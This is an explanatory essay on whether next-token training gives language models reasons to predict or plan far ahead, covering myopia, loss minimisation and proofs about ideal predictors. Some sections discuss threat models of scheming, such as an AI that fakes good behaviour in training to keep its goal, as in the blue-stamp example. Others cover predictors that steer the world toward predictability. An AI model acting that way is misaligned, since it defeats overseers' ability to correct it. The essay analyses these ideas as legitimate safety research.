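# Whether training objectives give language models a reason to predict far ahead

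## How next-token training works and what "long-horizon" can mean

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text as input and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Developers train it on existing writing by having it repeatedly predict what comes next from the text so far. People often draw conclusions from this training about how far ahead the finished model "thinks". Some conclude that it considers only one word at a time. Others conclude that it gives up accuracy now for accuracy later, or that it steers text towards passages that are easy to predict. These conclusions conflict partly because "long horizon" has several meanings, and partly because people go from a fact about training to a claim about the trained model without working through the steps between.

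### Tokens, probabilities and the loss

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The context is the sequence of tokens before the one being predicted. For any context, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and the probabilities add up to one. In an example from Stanford course slides (2025), the context is "So long and thanks for all", and the model assigns probabilities to "aardvark", "abaft", "the" and every other token in the vocabulary.

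Take a training text of $n$ tokens, $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, and a model with parameters $\theta$ (the adjustable numbers inside the network). The next-token loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came at position $t$. A term is zero if the model gave that token probability 1, and it grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0. If a model gives 0.5, 0.25 and 0.9 to the three tokens of a very short text, the terms (in natural logarithms) are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.11, and the loss is 0.73. Training software computes this loss over batches of text and works out the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise the loss fastest. It then moves the parameters a small step the opposite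 way, which lowers the loss, and starts again.

The next-token objective scores the whole text by adding up the scores for the one-token predictions at every position, all weighted equally.

### Teacher forcing and free-running generation

Suppose the training text reads "So long and thanks for all the fish", and after "all" the model gives most of its probability to "your". The loss at that position is high because the real next word is "the". The software then discards the guess, and the model predicts the following word from "So long and thanks for all the". In this method, called teacher forcing, the model always gets the correct history (Rose-Hulman slides, 2024).

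Using the model involves free-running generation. There is no real text to follow, so the software draws a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again. If it draws "your", every later prediction has "your" in its context.

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that critics of language models often confuse teacher-forced training with free-running generation. The familiar criticism that small errors compound over a long generation is about free-running generation, and it assumes that teacher forcing has already produced an accurate next-token predictor. They argue that teacher forcing fails to do this for certain classes of task.

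The difference between teacher forcing and free-running generation also matters for questions of horizon, because the model's outputs affect its later input only in free-running generation. Under teacher forcing, the next input comes from the training text, whatever the model predicts.

### Hidden states and attention

Most current language models are transformers, which are networks made of stacked layers. At each position in the text, a transformer holds a list of numbers called the hidden state, which starts as an encoding of the token at that position. Each layer updates the hidden state in two steps. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) describes these as a read followed by a compute. In the read step, called attention, the layer compares the hidden state at the current position with those at earlier positions, weights each by how well it matches,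 and brings in a weighted sum of the information stored there. In the compute step, a small feed-forward network processes the result at that position alone. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

A position in the text cannot attend to later positions. Otherwise, according to lecture notes from the University of Washington, next-word prediction would be trivial, because the model could copy the answer. The restriction also lets the software score all the positions of a training text in a single pass.

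The model therefore uses a hidden state both to predict the next token and to store information from the lower layers that later positions can read. For example, what the network computes about a person's name when the name first appears can still be read a hundred tokens later. But each position gets a fixed amount of computation, as Wu and colleagues point out, so work done for later positions may leave less for predicting the next token. Because the loss at later positions depends on earlier hidden states, training also adjusts the computation that produced those states.

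### Three properties called non-myopic

Researchers call a system myopic if it neglects the long term in favour of the short term. For language models, the word has referred to at least three properties, and much of the confusion about horizons comes from mixing them up. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a blog post by the pseudonymous researcher janus (2023), distinguishes them most clearly, as "cognitive myopia", "value myopia" and "consequence-blindness".

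Lookahead is computation about later tokens that a model carries out because it improves the prediction of the next one. Cognitive myopia is the absence of lookahead. For example, to predict the next move in the record of a chess game between strong players, it helps to work out how the opponent would reply and what would follow. A model that does this lowers its loss on the next token.

A value-myopic model would use its computation at each position only to predict the next token, whereas training a transformer optimises accuracy over the whole sequence. janus gives the example of "The Eiffel Tower", citing interpretability work in which models retrieve facts about a subject, such as its location, as soon as its name appears. The next word is almost certainly "is", so the location helps only later. The post concludes from this that a model "can and will" sacrifice some next-token accuracy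 for accuracy further on. The example shows that models retrieve information before it is useful, but not that doing so makes them any worse at predicting "is". In the comments, David Krueger asked whether the sacrifice would occur even with infinite capacity. Caspar Oesterheld thought not, because the conflict arises only where limited computation has to serve several predictions at once.

A model is consequence-blind if its predictions don't depend on what making them will cause, and consequence-sensitive if they partly do. Suppose that in the training texts a certain opening leads one time in ten to a long run of the same repeated word, and otherwise to varied prose. A consequence-blind model gives the repetition a probability of 10 per cent, while a consequence-sensitive one might give it 40 per cent, because once the generated text starts repeating, the rest is easy to predict. On janus's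 account, teacher forcing on human text gives no incentive for the higher figure, because the text already exists and no prediction can alter it. The inflated probability would raise the expected loss at that position without reducing the loss later.

Consequence-blindness does not limit what a model writes. A model that has learned from stories about ambitious people will still predict ambitious acts, but janus describes those acts as seeking power for the character in the text, not for the model. The argument also weakens when the training data depend on the model's own behaviour. This happens to some degree when a corpus contains text from language models, and much more directly when developers generate whole responses with the model and reward the good ones.

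Two published claims show how easily these properties are confused. Murphy and Megan (2022), in *Steering Behaviour*, wrote that plain next-token training offers no obvious incentive for non-myopia. Seven months later, janus wrote that such training does encourage it. Murphy and Megan had defined a non-myopic model as one that can accept a higher loss on the next token to get a lower loss over several tokens. This definition could refer to how the network spends its computation, in which case it describes optimisation for the whole sequence, or to which token the model emits, in which case it describes sensitivity to consequences. Janus says transformers undergo the first. Murphy and Megan seem to have meant the second, since the test they suggest for plain models is whether they steer towards more predictable text. On that reading the two posts agree. A commenter on *How LLMs are and are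 not myopic* reported that people most often have this second sense in mind too, meaning a model that outputs unlikely tokens because they make the rest of the text easier to predict.

### Goals that outlast training episodes

A fourth sense of "long-horizon" comes from the study of scheming, in which a model might behave well in training to gain power later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Two Concepts of an "Episode"*, asks whether a model might care about what happens after the episode ends. He defines an episode as the span of time after an action within which training directly pressures the model to consider consequences, because the gradient responds to them. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the span cannot exceed six months, and it may be far shorter.

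His example is a model trained to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. It might learn that goal, or it might learn to collect as many as possible over all time. Both goals could earn the same reward, and training would then not remove the longer-term one.

One can work out whether an objective rewards the other three senses (lookahead, whole-sequence accuracy and steering) from the loss and the way the data arise. But the gradient doesn't directly push for or against a goal that extends beyond the episode. If such a goal appears, it has some other cause, such as being simpler for the network to represent. Carlsmith also warns against deciding by intuition what counts as an episode. Someone who treated predicting one token as an episode, and inferred that nothing in training pushes a language model to prepare for later tokens, would be wrong.

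### Why the horizon matters

Some safety researchers have hoped for systems with short horizons. *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021) presents certain myopic agents as a possible way to build safe general AI. The post uses a toy case in which pressing a button earns an agent 1 point in this episode but subtracts 10 in the next. An agent that doesn't press the button gives up reward now for more reward later. Deception involves the same trade, since a deceptive model does what its trainers want now so that it can pursue something else once they release it. An agent that cares only about the current episode presses the button and, one might hope, has no reason to deceive. The post also lists ways this hope can fail. For example, an agent that expects its earlier selves to reason exactly as it does may refrain from pressing, because its own restraint is evidence that they refrained too and that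 it will not be penalized in this episode.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that is indifferent to the consequences of its predictions but still has a long planning horizon. The system estimates the probability of statements about the world, including statements about the distant effects of its own answers. It is trained on a fixed dataset, and no signal about the effects of deployed predictions may influence its training or the choice of which saved version to release. Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the probability that training yields a dangerous predictor, but the bound is small only if dangerous predictors are rare at every level of loss and training does not happen to concentrate on them. The argument does not carry over to ordinary language models, because these are trained on human writing, which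 Bengio and colleagues regard as a likely source of unintended goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier account of the same design, describes the danger they want to exclude, which is that an AI that maximised the long-term accuracy of its predictions might improve its accuracy by making the world more predictable.

People who want more capable systems tend to want longer horizons. What to write next in a proof or a program depends on where it is heading, and janus expects a model without any lookahead to be badly handicapped. Multi-token prediction encourages lookahead by training a model with added outputs that predict several later tokens from one position. Ordinary next-token training may also produce some lookahead. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information the computation before an output contains about later tokens.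 Models trained with either method had comparatively more of this information on a task that required planning, while on a grammar task it faded steadily with distance. A model could have this kind of lookahead and still be consequence-blind, so the hope for safety need not conflict with the hope for capability.

### From the objective to the behaviour

Most claims about a language model's horizon that start from its training objective share one form:

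1. The trained model minimises its loss.
2. The loss rewards behaviour B, in the sense that B would improve the score.
3. So the model does B.

If B is "steering text towards easy passages", this is the worry about predictors that make their surroundings more predictable. If B is "ignoring everything after the next token", it is the dismissal of language models as mere next-token predictors. Step 2 is the one people can check on paper, but the answer can depend on the training procedure. Steering cannot lower the loss on a fixed text, but it might help a model whose score depends on text it generated.

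Even if the loss rewards B, the model may not do B, since models that score equally well in training may behave differently elsewhere, as in the gold coins example. If the loss does not reward B, it is no safer to conclude that the model will not do B. *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition for this reason. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes a similar point by analogy with evolution. Selection for reproduction shaped the human brain, but a person doing arithmetic is not thinking about reproduction.

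In step 1, "minimises" may mean that training reduced the loss, that the loss reached the lowest value any model could attain, or that the model itself acts to keep the loss low.

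## Whether trained models minimise their training loss

The statement that a trained model minimises its loss can mean four things:

1. Descent: the optimiser takes steps that lower an estimate of the loss.
2. Minimum: the finished weights lie near the lowest loss that the architecture can reach.
3. Prediction: on text like the training text, the model's outputs approximate those of an ideal predictor.
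4. Pursuit: the model itself aims at low loss, as a chess program aims at a win.

Descent is true almost by construction. Pursuit does not follow from the other three claims, even if all of them hold. Arguments about horizons go wrong when the evidence supports one claim but the conclusion depends on another.

### Descent

Each training step uses the loss on a single batch of texts, which only estimates the loss on the whole corpus. If the step is small enough, the loss on that batch falls, but the loss on other text may rise because the same weights serve many purposes.

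Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) measured this interference in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They trained language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text and mixed in a small artificial task at a controlled frequency. In the 20-million-parameter model, updates from ordinary text often interfered with the direction that mattered for the rare task, while in the 1-billion-parameter model the two were almost perpendicular. A small model could learn something from a few examples of the rare task and lose it before it saw the next ones.

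Some arguments about how far ahead language models learn to predict depend only on training following the gradient of the loss, whether or not it reaches a minimum. For example, the gradient from errors at later positions changes the computation at earlier positions, however far training is from finished.

### Distance from the minimum

Loss falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow. Huang and colleagues use the standard formula

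$$L(N, D) = L_0 + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the amount of training data, and $A$ and $B$ are constants. $L_0$ is the irreducible loss, which remains because nobody could predict text with certainty. For one well-known set of measurements, $\alpha$ is about 0.46 and $\beta$ about 0.51. Ten times as many parameters would then leave 35 per cent of the second term, and ten times as much data would leave 31 per cent of the third. Neither term reaches zero at any finite size. So no real model has the lowest loss that any predictor could have, although the formula is a fit to data and may not hold at extreme sizes.

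The lowest loss that a particular architecture can reach is a different standard, and a model could meet it while failing at some tasks. Huang and colleagues prove this for a simplified network that learns a mixture of tasks and has room for a fixed number of features. The loss is lowest when the network keeps the features with the highest utility, which is the task's frequency multiplied by how much of the task the feature explains. Suppose a common task makes up 90 per cent of the data and has two features, with strengths 1 and 0.25, while a rare task makes up 10 per cent and has one feature of strength 1. The utilities are 0.9, 0.225 and 0.1. A network with room for two features reaches its lowest loss by using both for the common task and learning nothing about the rare one, even though a single feature would have been enough to learn the rare task.

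A failure on a rare task is therefore poor evidence that training stopped before reaching the minimum loss. Varying the order of the data gives better evidence. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues kept the total number of artificial examples fixed and varied their spacing, from one example in every batch to a hundred examples in every hundredth batch. Wide gaps left the model with a higher loss on the task. The architecture and the number of examples were the same in every run, so the network could have reached a lower loss on that task than it did with wide gaps. The experiment did not cover the largest models or models trained for unusually long. Bachmann and Nagarajan's planning task, which models fail to learn through next-token training, also counts against the claim that trained models minimise their training loss.

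Whether trained models minimise their training loss matters for any argument about the best model of some kind. The myopia gap, for example, is the difference in loss between the best model trained without adjusting earlier computation to reduce later errors and the best model trained normally. Experiments can only compare the models that training finds, which may not be the best.

### Calibration and the ideal predictor

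The next-token loss is a proper loss, which means that its expected value is lowest when the stated probabilities equal the true ones. If $p$ is the true distribution of the next token and $q$ is the model's, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[-\log q(x)] = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q).$$

The entropy $H(p)$ measures how unpredictable the token is and does not depend on the model. The other term measures how far $q$ is from $p$, and it is zero only when they are equal. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) concludes that minimising this loss promotes calibration, provided the training data represent the task. A model is calibrated if, for example, things it gives an 80 per cent probability happen 80 per cent of the time.

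A model can be calibrated without being near the minimum of its training loss. Suppose it assigns a probability of 80 per cent to each of a class of events that happen 60 per cent of the time. Its expected loss on them is 0.78, and lowering the probability to 60 per cent would reduce the loss to 0.67. This correction requires no new knowledge about the events, so training should make it early. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) builds on this idea with a theory that connects calibration to "local-loss-optimality", which roughly means that no simple adjustment of the outputs would lower the loss. The theory predicts that base models, trained only to predict text, will also be calibrated about the meaning of their answers, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. This should happen when the model can estimate the distribution of its own answers before producing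 the first token. The theory makes no such prediction for models later trained with reinforcement learning, which may destroy the calibration.

The evidence is mixed. According to *Uncertainty Distillation* (2025), neural networks are prone to miscalibration even when trained with proper losses. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) tests whether the text a model generates is as unpredictable to the model as human text is. Further training to follow instructions reduced the mismatch in the Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 families, so the base models must have had one. In Llama 3, this training seemed to increase the mismatch, possibly because of a fault in the set-up. A model can thus be well calibrated on the next token of human text and still drift from that text's level of predictability when it writes at length.

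Calibration is also weak evidence that models are approaching the ideal predictor. A weather forecaster who says "30 per cent" every day, in a place where it rains on 30 per cent of days, is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish rainy days from dry ones. Falling loss is better evidence, but how close models have come is uncertain because researchers can only estimate the ideal predictor's loss, $L_0$, by extrapolation.

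The results about long-range prediction rely on the prediction claim because they assume a predictor whose next-token probabilities are exactly right. How well they apply to a real model depends on how much the errors in its probabilities matter.

### Predictions from the objective that came true

The strongest support for reasoning from the training objective comes from predictions that researchers made this way and then tested. In *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) asked what errors to expect from a system trained to predict internet text. They tested five models (Claude 3, Gemini 1.0, Llama 3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) on 11 tasks, including reversing a list of words, counting, sorting, forming acronyms and decoding simple ciphers. Most of the tasks have one right answer that a short procedure will find, so a model's accuracy shouldn't depend on whether that answer is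 a common sort of sentence.

Their reason for thinking it would matter comes from Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\, P(\text{output}).$$

Rot-13 is a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Only one sentence could have produced a given coded message, so $P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})$ is zero for every other sentence, and the general frequency of the sentence, $P(\text{output})$, doesn't affect the answer. But a model's estimates are imperfect, so several candidates keep some probability. If the model's estimate of $P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})$ is 90 times as high for the correct but odd sentence as for a similar, ordinary one, and the ordinary sentence is 1,000 times as common, the product of the two probabilities is about 11 times as high for the ordinary sentence, and the model gets the answer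 wrong. GPT-4 made errors of this kind. For example, it wrote "changed" where the correct decoding said that names were "chanted" for security reasons.

McCoy and colleagues therefore predicted higher accuracy when the correct answer was probable text, and found it in nearly every case. The exceptions were Claude 3 on acronyms, where the effect was not significant, and Gemini 1.0 on ciphers, where the model never succeeded. They also predicted that models would do worse on rare versions of a task, because their training data would contain fewer examples. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages for shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common on the web, and under 3 per cent for every other shift. Three of the models converted Celsius to Fahrenheit, $\frac{9}{5}x + 32$, much more reliably than they computed $\frac{7}{5}x + 31$. All five sorted words better into alphabetical order than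 into reverse alphabetical order. Finally, they predicted that the probability of the input would matter less than that of the answer, because models can often handle unfamiliar inputs. It had little effect on most tasks, but a large effect on recalling a public figure's birthday, which a model cannot work out from the name.

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) later tested step-by-step reasoning in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, by asking GPT-4 to decode single words written in a shift cipher. With a plain prompt, its accuracy was zero for most shifts. A prompt to decode one letter at a time raised the average to 32 per cent, but accuracy was still much higher for words such as "mariner" than for strings such as "xcbrouw", and still peaked at a shift of 13. On the same problem with numbers in place of letters, GPT-4 was nearly perfect, so it could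 do the arithmetic that decoding requires. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar trends on the letter task.

OpenAI's o1, which the company trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering, did better. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024), McCoy and colleagues found that an early version of o1 did almost as well on rare versions of tasks as on common ones. The difference reappeared when they made the tasks harder, for example by asking the model to sort words that all began with the letter "i". On acronyms, its accuracy was 100 per cent for the common version and 99.9 per cent for the rare one, but it used far more reasoning tokens on the rare one. Throughout, the model's performance also depended on how probable the answer was.

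| Task | Model | Accuracy, probable answers | Accuracy, improbable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a list of words | GPT-4 | 97% | 53% |
| Swapping articles with the preceding word | GPT-4 | 83% | 2% |
| Decoding sentences in rot-13 | GPT-4 | 51% | 13% |
| Decoding single words, step by step | GPT-4 | 70% | 26% |
| Decoding sentences in a shift cipher | o1 (early version) | 92% | 47% |

The evidence on newer models is less direct. *Strategy-Induct* (2026), which generates written strategies for models to follow, reports that its largest gains in decoding were on the less common shifts. It also helped two weaker reasoning models. This suggests that the models could carry out the procedure but did not reliably use it on their own. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested recent models on textbook probability exercises and on problems with counterintuitive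 answers. Performance differed markedly between the two sets and with how much the models were set to reason. The errors showed "token bias", meaning that superficial features of the wording affected the answers. But problems with counterintuitive answers may simply be harder, and unlike the cipher experiments, this comparison does not isolate the effect of the answer's probability.

These results support using the training objective to predict behaviour, but they also suggest that models do not reach the minimum of their training loss. In training text, the correct decoding usually follows a message labelled as rot-13, so an ideal predictor would give that decoding most of the probability, however odd the sentence. McCoy and colleagues derived the effect from noise in the model's estimates. They predicted it correctly by assuming that the model had learned the statistics of text well but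 the cipher badly.

The results are also not specific to next-token prediction. McCoy and colleagues say that any system that models the distribution of text would likely be sensitive to the probability of word sequences, and that any statistical learner would probably do worse on rare tasks. So the experiments cannot distinguish the effects of a next-token objective from those of an objective that scores longer stretches of text. The experiments also don't show what happens inside the network. In a footnote to *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), the earlier version of the paper, McCoy and colleagues say they do not claim that models compute the two factors in Bayes' rule.

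### Equal loss, different behaviour

Even a model that predicts its training text perfectly could behave unexpectedly elsewhere. Suppose, as before, that an opening leads one time in ten to a long run of the same repeated word. Model A always gives the repetition a probability of 10 per cent. Model B does so when the context is human writing, but gives it 40 per cent when the context contains text that B generated. If the training data contain only human writing, both models have an expected loss of 0.325 at that position. The gradient cannot favour A over B, because their outputs in training are identical. When the models continue from their own text, B falls into repetition four times as often as A.

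Training on human text does penalise a third model, C, which gives the repetition a probability of 40 per cent everywhere. Its expected loss at that position is 0.551, which is 0.226 above the minimum. But if the opening accounts for one token in ten million, this error raises the average loss by only about 0.00000002, and other demands on the network could easily outweigh correcting it. A low average loss is therefore weak evidence of how a model behaves in rare contexts, and no evidence of how it behaves in contexts that never occur in training.

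When several solutions are equally good, which one training finds depends on what the network represents easily and what the optimiser reaches first. Unlike Model A, Model B needs some way to recognise its own text, so a preference for simpler solutions would favour A. But simplicity does not always favour the harmless option, because a goal without a time limit can be simpler than one with a limit, as with Carlsmith's gold coins. *Non-myopia stories*, a blog post from 2023, uses the example of developers who reward an AI each evening for the stamps it collected that day. The goal "maximise stamps indefinitely" is shorter than one that ends at 11:59 pm.

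### Whether a model aims at low loss

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that reinforcement learning, in which developers give a system numerical rewards for its behaviour, changes the network by strengthening the computations that came before a reward. A system trained this way may end up with many dispositions that led to reward in the past without having reward as its goal. Turner was criticising the assumption, which people often make, that a capable system trained this way will try to get reward.

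The same reasoning applies to the next-token loss. The software computes the loss after the model has produced its probabilities, and the loss is not part of the model's input. A network can predict well because its weights encode grammar, geography and chess, without representing the loss. A network could also learn to represent its own expected loss and act on it, but low loss alone is no evidence that it has.

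Commenters on *Non-myopia stories* disagreed about how far Turner's point extends. One objected that the training described in the post would produce only a system that repeats behaviours like those that brought stamps before, not a stamp maximiser. Another replied that a system that plans using a model of its surroundings would outperform one that relies on habit, because it can adapt before it suffers losses, and that training would therefore select for planning. The first commenter answered that explicit planning does better only if the system's model of the world is accurate enough, nothing in the environment exploits its mistakes, and no policy that is easier to find does as well with the same computing power. The second thought these conditions were either easy to meet or applied equally to systems that don't plan.

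In a further reply that is evidently his, Turner conceded that a system does optimise reward if most of its power comes from an explicit search that scores possible futures by reward. He denied that this describes AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, as a whole. The other commenter thought it did, because AlphaZero searches ahead through positions that it ultimately scores by who wins. An ordinary language model has no built-in search that scores possible futures by next-token loss, so if it pursues low loss, the network itself must have learned to do so during training.

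Turner's argument leaves open whether a model has some other goal. Inner alignment is the match between a model's learned goals, if it has any, and its training objective. In *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, janus considers a match more likely, though not guaranteed, for models trained to predict than for models trained in other ways. The post adds that many researchers expect that predicting answers to hard planning problems requires non-myopic structures.

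A model with the wrong goal could score better in training if it cares about the long run. *Non-myopia stories* gives an argument from the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, in which an AI is rewarded for collecting stamps of every colour but wants only blue ones. If it cares only about today, it passes up the other stamps and scores badly. If it cares about the long run and understands that training will alter it, it might collect every colour now in order to keep its goal and pursue blue stamps later. Training might then push it towards the longer horizon, because that raises the score. Training could instead correct the goal, but according to the post, changing the horizon might be the smaller change, since the correct goal could be complicated to encode. Nobody in the exchange offers evidence about which change is easier in a real network, so the argument shows that this outcome is possible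 but not how likely it is.

If the pursuit claim were true, it would matter most in free-running generation. Unlike a model that had merely learned to predict human text, a model that aimed at low loss would have a reason to write text that it can easily predict.

### Incentives that are present, revealed and pursued

Between "the loss rewards this behaviour" and "the model does it" there is an intermediate question, which is whether the training method can find the behaviour at all. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, therefore distinguish three things:

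- An incentive is present if the behaviour would improve performance.
- It is revealed to a learner if the learner would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. Otherwise it is hidden.
- It is pursued if the learner actually performs the behaviour.

Their example is a system that recommends articles and is scored on how well it predicts users' clicks. Some users are easier to predict than others, so the system could raise its score by driving away the difficult ones. That incentive exists, but it may be hidden if the training method adjusts each prediction without taking into account which users come back later.

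Changing the training method could reveal the incentive without changing the score. In population-based training, several systems learn in parallel, and the method periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of systems from the best fifth. A system that happened to drive away difficult users would do well at the next comparison, and its weights would be copied to other systems. Even then, the systems might not pursue the incentive, because the effect could be too hard to learn or too small compared with other ways to improve.

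A learner may fail to show a behaviour because it lacks capacity or training, so the behaviour's absence doesn't show that the incentive is hidden. To separate these explanations, Krueger and colleagues built "unit tests", problems so simple that a learner will almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it. They also point out that hiding an incentive doesn't rule out the behaviour, which can still occur by accident.

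In these terms, a language model trained on a fixed collection of human text has no incentive to steer towards easy passages. It would have one if later collections included its own writing, because steering could make them easier to predict. Ordinary gradient descent would still treat each collection as given, which would tend to hide the incentive. Comparing many models over several rounds of this process, and keeping those with the lowest loss, might reveal it. *Non-myopia stories* suggests that engineers' routine tuning of training settings could act as such an outer selection process, but describes it as fairly weak and leaves open whether it is strong enough to matter.

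### When the assumption is safe to use

If a behaviour would lower a model's training loss, it is reasonable to infer that the model has learned it when three conditions hold. The behaviour must help in contexts that are common in the training text, the gradient from that improvement must reach the computation responsible, and the network must be able to learn the behaviour. The best evidence for the third condition is that models of similar size have learned things about as rare and complicated. Retrieving facts about a well-known name easily meets these conditions, but decoding a rare cipher did not, at least in GPT-4.

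The opposite inference, that a model won't do something because the loss does not reward it, holds only if the behaviour raises the loss often enough for training to correct it. A habit that does not raise the training loss can survive, as model B's does. The inference also applies only to text like the training text, and it may fail once developers train the model further on a different objective.

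Neither inference supports the claim that a model is trying to keep its loss low. Testing that claim requires situations in which predicting well and pursuing low loss lead to different outputs.

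## Why a perfect next-token predictor is also a perfect long-range predictor

A predictor whose next-token probabilities are exactly right also gives exactly the right probabilities to the next sentence, the next page and the whole text. It therefore can't improve its long-range predictions by accepting worse next-token ones. The proof relies on next-token probabilities multiplying to give the probability of a whole text, and on the next-token loss being proper, which means that the true probabilities minimize its expected value.

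### The proof

Let $p$ be the true distribution of texts, from which the training data come, and let $q$ be the model's distribution. By the chain rule of probability, the model's probability for a text of $n$ tokens is

$$q(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} q(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}).$$

If one text in twenty begins with "The", and one in a hundred of those continues with "cat", then one text in 2,000 begins with "The cat". Multiplying next-token probabilities in this way gives the probability of a whole text, and it assumes nothing about language. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) note in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that any model of sequences can be written as such a product. Next-token probabilities can also be calculated from whole-text probabilities. The probability that "cat" follows "The" is the total probability of all texts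 that begin with "The cat", divided by the total for all texts that begin with "The". Next-token probabilities and whole-text probabilities therefore describe the same distribution.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the next-token loss $L$ is the average of the terms in that sum. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, use this to show that

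$$n L(q) = -\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\log q(x_1, \ldots, x_n)\right] = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q),$$

where the entropy $H(p)$ and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ now refer to whole texts instead of single tokens. Any change that lowers the expected next-token loss therefore raises the expected log probability of whole texts by a matching amount. There is no separate whole-text score that next-token training neglects.

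The loss is proper because the divergence is never negative and is zero only when $q = p$. This follows from the inequality $\log z \le z - 1$, which is an equality only at $z = 1$. Summing over the texts that can occur,

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)} \le \sum_x p(x)\left(\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} - 1\right) = \sum_x q(x) - 1 \le 0.$$

So a predictor reaches the lowest possible loss only if it gives every text its true probability. Its next-token probabilities must then be right in every context that can occur, and multiplying them gives the right probability for any later stretch:

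$$q(x_{t+1}, \ldots, x_{t+m} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t) = p(x_{t+1}, \ldots, x_{t+m} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t).$$

This holds for every length $m$. The ideal predictor would be the same if developers scored the model on the joint log probability of the next hundred tokens. It would also be the same if they weighted errors late in a text a thousand times as heavily as early ones, because it already has the lowest expected loss at every position.

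An ideal predictor therefore cannot make the exchange in Murphy and Megan's definition of non-myopia, a higher loss now for a lower loss later. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* claims that models "sacrifice" next-token accuracy, which can be true only if their capacity is limited or they are trained on an objective other than the next-token loss.

### A two-token example

Suppose every text has two tokens. The first is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, the second token is C, D, E or F, all equally likely. After B, it is always G. BG then has probability 0.4, and AC, AD, AE and AF each have probability 0.15.

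An honest predictor, which states the true probabilities, has an expected loss on the first token of

$$-0.6 \ln 0.6 - 0.4 \ln 0.4 = 0.673$$

nats, the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural. On the second token it loses $\ln 4 = 1.386$ after A and nothing after B, which averages $0.6 \times 1.386 = 0.832$. The total is 1.505 nats. Scoring the five whole texts directly gives the same figure.

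Now take a predictor that favours B because everything after B is easy. It gives B a probability of 0.9 and is otherwise honest. Its expected loss on the first token rises to

$$-0.6 \ln 0.1 - 0.4 \ln 0.9 = 1.424.$$

A predictor that favours B still has a loss of 0.832 nats on the second token, so its total loss is about 2.26 nats. Under teacher forcing, six in ten texts begin with A regardless of its prediction, and in each of those texts the second token has the same four possibilities. Favouring B therefore adds 0.751 nats to the loss on the first token without reducing the loss on the second.

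The example also shows why the loss has to be proper. Suppose the developers instead scored a single guess by how often it was right. The best guess for the first token would be A, which is right 60 per cent of the time. The best guess for the whole text would be BG, which is right 40 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for any single text beginning with A, so the best short-range and long-range guesses would conflict. With the log loss, the predictor outputs probabilities, and the same probabilities are best for predicting both the first token and the whole text.

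### Decoding is a separate choice

A trained model outputs probabilities, and a decoding method turns them into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step. With the honest predictor above, greedy decoding picks A and then one of four equally likely tokens. The resulting text has a probability of 0.15, while BG has a probability of 0.4.

The predictor gives BG its true probability. Greedy decoding misses BG because it never compares whole texts, which can make the predictor look short-sighted to someone who sees only the output. Greedy decoding can also go wrong later in a text. In an example from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), taking a less probable token at the second step leads to a more probable sequence overall. *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection* (2021) points out that the problem disappears if a task has exactly one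 correct output and the model is ideal, because the right token then has a probability of 1 at every step.

Finding the most probable whole text doesn't always give better output. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of decoding methods, describes machine translation experiments in which an exact search for the most probable output often returned the empty sequence. One possible reason is that a sentence has many acceptable translations, which split the probability among them, so each can be less probable than the single empty output.

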